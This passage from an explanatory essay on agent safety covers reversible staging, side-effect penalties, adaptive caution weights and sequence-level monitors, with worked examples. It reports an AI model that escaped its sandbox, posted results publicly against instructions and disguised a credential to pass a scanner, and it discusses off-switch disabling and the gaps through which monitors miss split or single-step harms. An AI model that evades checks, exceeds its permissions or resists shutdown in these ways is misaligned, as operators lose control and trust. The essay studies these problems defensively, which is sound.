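MONA restricts what an agent learns. An operator can also restrict what it does, by preferring steps that somebody can undo and leaving irreversible steps until last. On the server, the plan could have three stages:

1. The agent copies the logs to a second machine and checks that the copy is complete and readable.
2. It deletes the originals, which frees the disk.
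3. After 90 days, a person decides whether to delete the copy.

With the copy of the logs, the monthly review finds the fraudulent payment and the company complains to the bank in time. The commitment point moves from day 3, when the deleted logs became unrecoverable, to day 30, the bank's deadline. Nobody has to simulate the review, the bank or the auditor, but somebody still has to judge whether 90 days is long enough and whether the copy will remain readable.

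A rough estimate of the risk is enough to justify archiving the logs. If the archive costs $50 and missing evidence would cost $50,000, archiving is worthwhile whenever the chance of needing them exceeds one in 1,000.

Staged execution also helps when a change affects many machines. An operator could change a setting on 3 servers and wait before changing the other 297. If the delay before harm appears is exponentially distributed with a mean of 50 days, the operator would see the harm within 50 days 63 percent of the time, and within 150 days 95 percent of the time. The operator observes the consequences instead of simulating them, so no prediction error builds up, but the test takes as long as the real delay. It can also miss harms that depend on scale. For example, three shops that cut their prices may not start a price war that 300 would.

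### Measuring side effects

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose a general measure of side effects that doesn't need a list of harms. They call it attainable utility preservation. The developer gives the agent some auxiliary goals besides its task, and the agent estimates how much each action would change its ability to achieve them:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

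Here Qᵢ is the most reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent divides the penalty by the sum of the Qᵢ values for doing nothing, multiplies the result by a weight, λ, and subtracts the product from the reward for the task.

Suppose the server agent has three auxiliary goals, with these invented scores:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Delete the logs | Archive, then delete |
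|---|---|---|---|
| Trace a payment | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Explain last month's crash | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Install a large database | 2 | 7 | 7 |

Deleting the logs changes the scores by 20 in total, and archiving them by 7. Dividing by 20 gives penalties of 1 and 0.35. If deletion earns a task reward of 1 and archiving, which takes more work, earns 0.8, the agent would delete the logs without a penalty. Subtracting the penalties, each multiplied by λ = 0.67, leaves 0.33 for deletion and 0.57 for archiving, so the agent archives the logs.

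The penalty counts gains as well as losses in the agent's ability to achieve auxiliary goals, because an agent that gains ability by avoiding shutdown is harder to correct. These goals don't have to specify the harm. Turner and colleagues chose them at random in five small grid worlds, with side effects such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. The full method got the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary agent failed in three.

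The simple version of the formula can set the penalty for delayed effects too low. In one of the grid worlds, the agent will be shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps. If staying on earns 1 per step and each step counts 0.4 percent less than the one before, disabling the switch should carry a penalty of 250. But after one step of doing nothing, the agent could still disable the switch, so the formula gives a penalty of only 1. Turner and colleagues solved this by simulating both choices for nine steps with a perfect model. With a learned model, these simulations would introduce the rollout errors that restricting the plan was supposed to avoid.

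The same problem arises with logs that stay recoverable for three days after deletion. Deleting them barely changes what the agent could achieve, because it could restore them at the next step. If it then does nothing until new files overwrite them, it incurs no further penalty, because the penalty for doing nothing is zero by definition. A nine-step comparison would detect the loss if each step were a day, but not if each were an hour.

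The choice of comparison matters too. An agent that measures its effects against a world where it never acted may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect the reward, and then put the vase back on the belt to break. The weight λ is also hard to set. When it was above 1, the agents in these experiments never reached their goal.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically and replace the auxiliary goals with scores from any set of overseers. After each action, they update it as follows:

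new λ = λ + η(loss − α)

Here α is the failure rate the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.02 and η = 0.1, a failure with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.098 and a success lowers it by 0.002, so 49 successes cancel one failure. In tests on coding tasks and text games, failure rates closely matched their targets.

This works if failures show up soon after the action and the operator can tolerate a few of them. But the missing logs would look like a success for six weeks, and λ would fall in the meantime.

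### Judging the whole sequence so far

Rules about single actions can miss a harm that is obvious from the sequence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on one problem for very long periods. In one evaluation, it was told to post its results only to Slack. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then posted the results on a public website, as the benchmark's own instructions asked. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner.

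OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions so far and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a limit. It checks what outcome the sequence is working toward as well as whether the latest action is allowed. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the missed ones to be low severity. It gives no detection rates, and the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in the replays. OpenAI also says it has seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored limited access.

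A monitor like this judges actions that have already happened, so it doesn't have to predict them. It can also combine weak evidence. Suppose one session in 1,000 involves an attempt to get around a limit, and each of several odd steps is independently three times as likely in such a session. One odd step raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, which hardly justifies an interruption. Eight raise it to 87 percent. But if the third odd step does the damage, the probability is still under 3 percent when the damage occurs.

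The monitor may find nothing suspicious on the server. The agent deletes the logs to free space, as the user asked, without bypassing any limit, and the harm depends on what people do later. A monitor that reads each session separately could also miss a plan divided among many agents, like those that attacked Hugging Face in July.

Training an agent to satisfy a weak monitor can make matters worse, because it removes only the behaviour the monitor detects. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance. The concern applies less to a monitor that only pauses sessions, provided its alarms aren't used to train the agent.

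### Late harm, lasting traces and the cost of waiting

A short-sighted agent can still cause harm that appears later. Deleting the logs takes a single step, so if the overseer regards old logs as clutter, MONA will reinforce the deletion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't address single-step hacks and can't guarantee that an agent won't stumble on a multi-step one.

MONA removes the incentive to search for multi-step hacks. Such search can greatly increase risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 ways to free disk space, the same check left a 0.6 percent risk when the agent chose at random among the approved plans, and a 99.4 percent risk when harmful shortcuts always scored best. An agent that earns nothing extra from shortcuts should be closer to the random case, as long as its overseer doesn't rate them highly.

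Calling a step reversible is also a prediction. OpenAI quickly closed the public post its model had made, but other participants in the benchmark had already read it, so closing it couldn't undo the disclosure. Six later record submissions cite the post, including one by another company's AI model.

The prediction about the logs is much easier to test, because the operator can restore the copy on another machine before the agent deletes the originals. A ban on irreversible actions is harder to enforce. Farquhar and colleagues note that forbidding an agent to delete files permanently works only where people know which actions are dangerous and there are few other ways to get the same result. For example, an agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it.

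Delay and refusal can also cause harm. An outbreak keeps growing while a vaccination campaign waits for approval. Keeping an archive may break a rule requiring a company to delete personal data. Overman and Bayati warn that too much caution prevents an agent from acting. Their guarantee also requires a fallback action that is itself safe.

Before an agent waits for approval, somebody has to predict how long it can safely wait. If the server has 10 gigabytes free and the logs grow by 5 gigabytes a day, the disk will be full in two days, so a three-day approval would come too late. Moving the logs to the second machine right away frees the space without destroying the records, so people can decide later whether to delete them.
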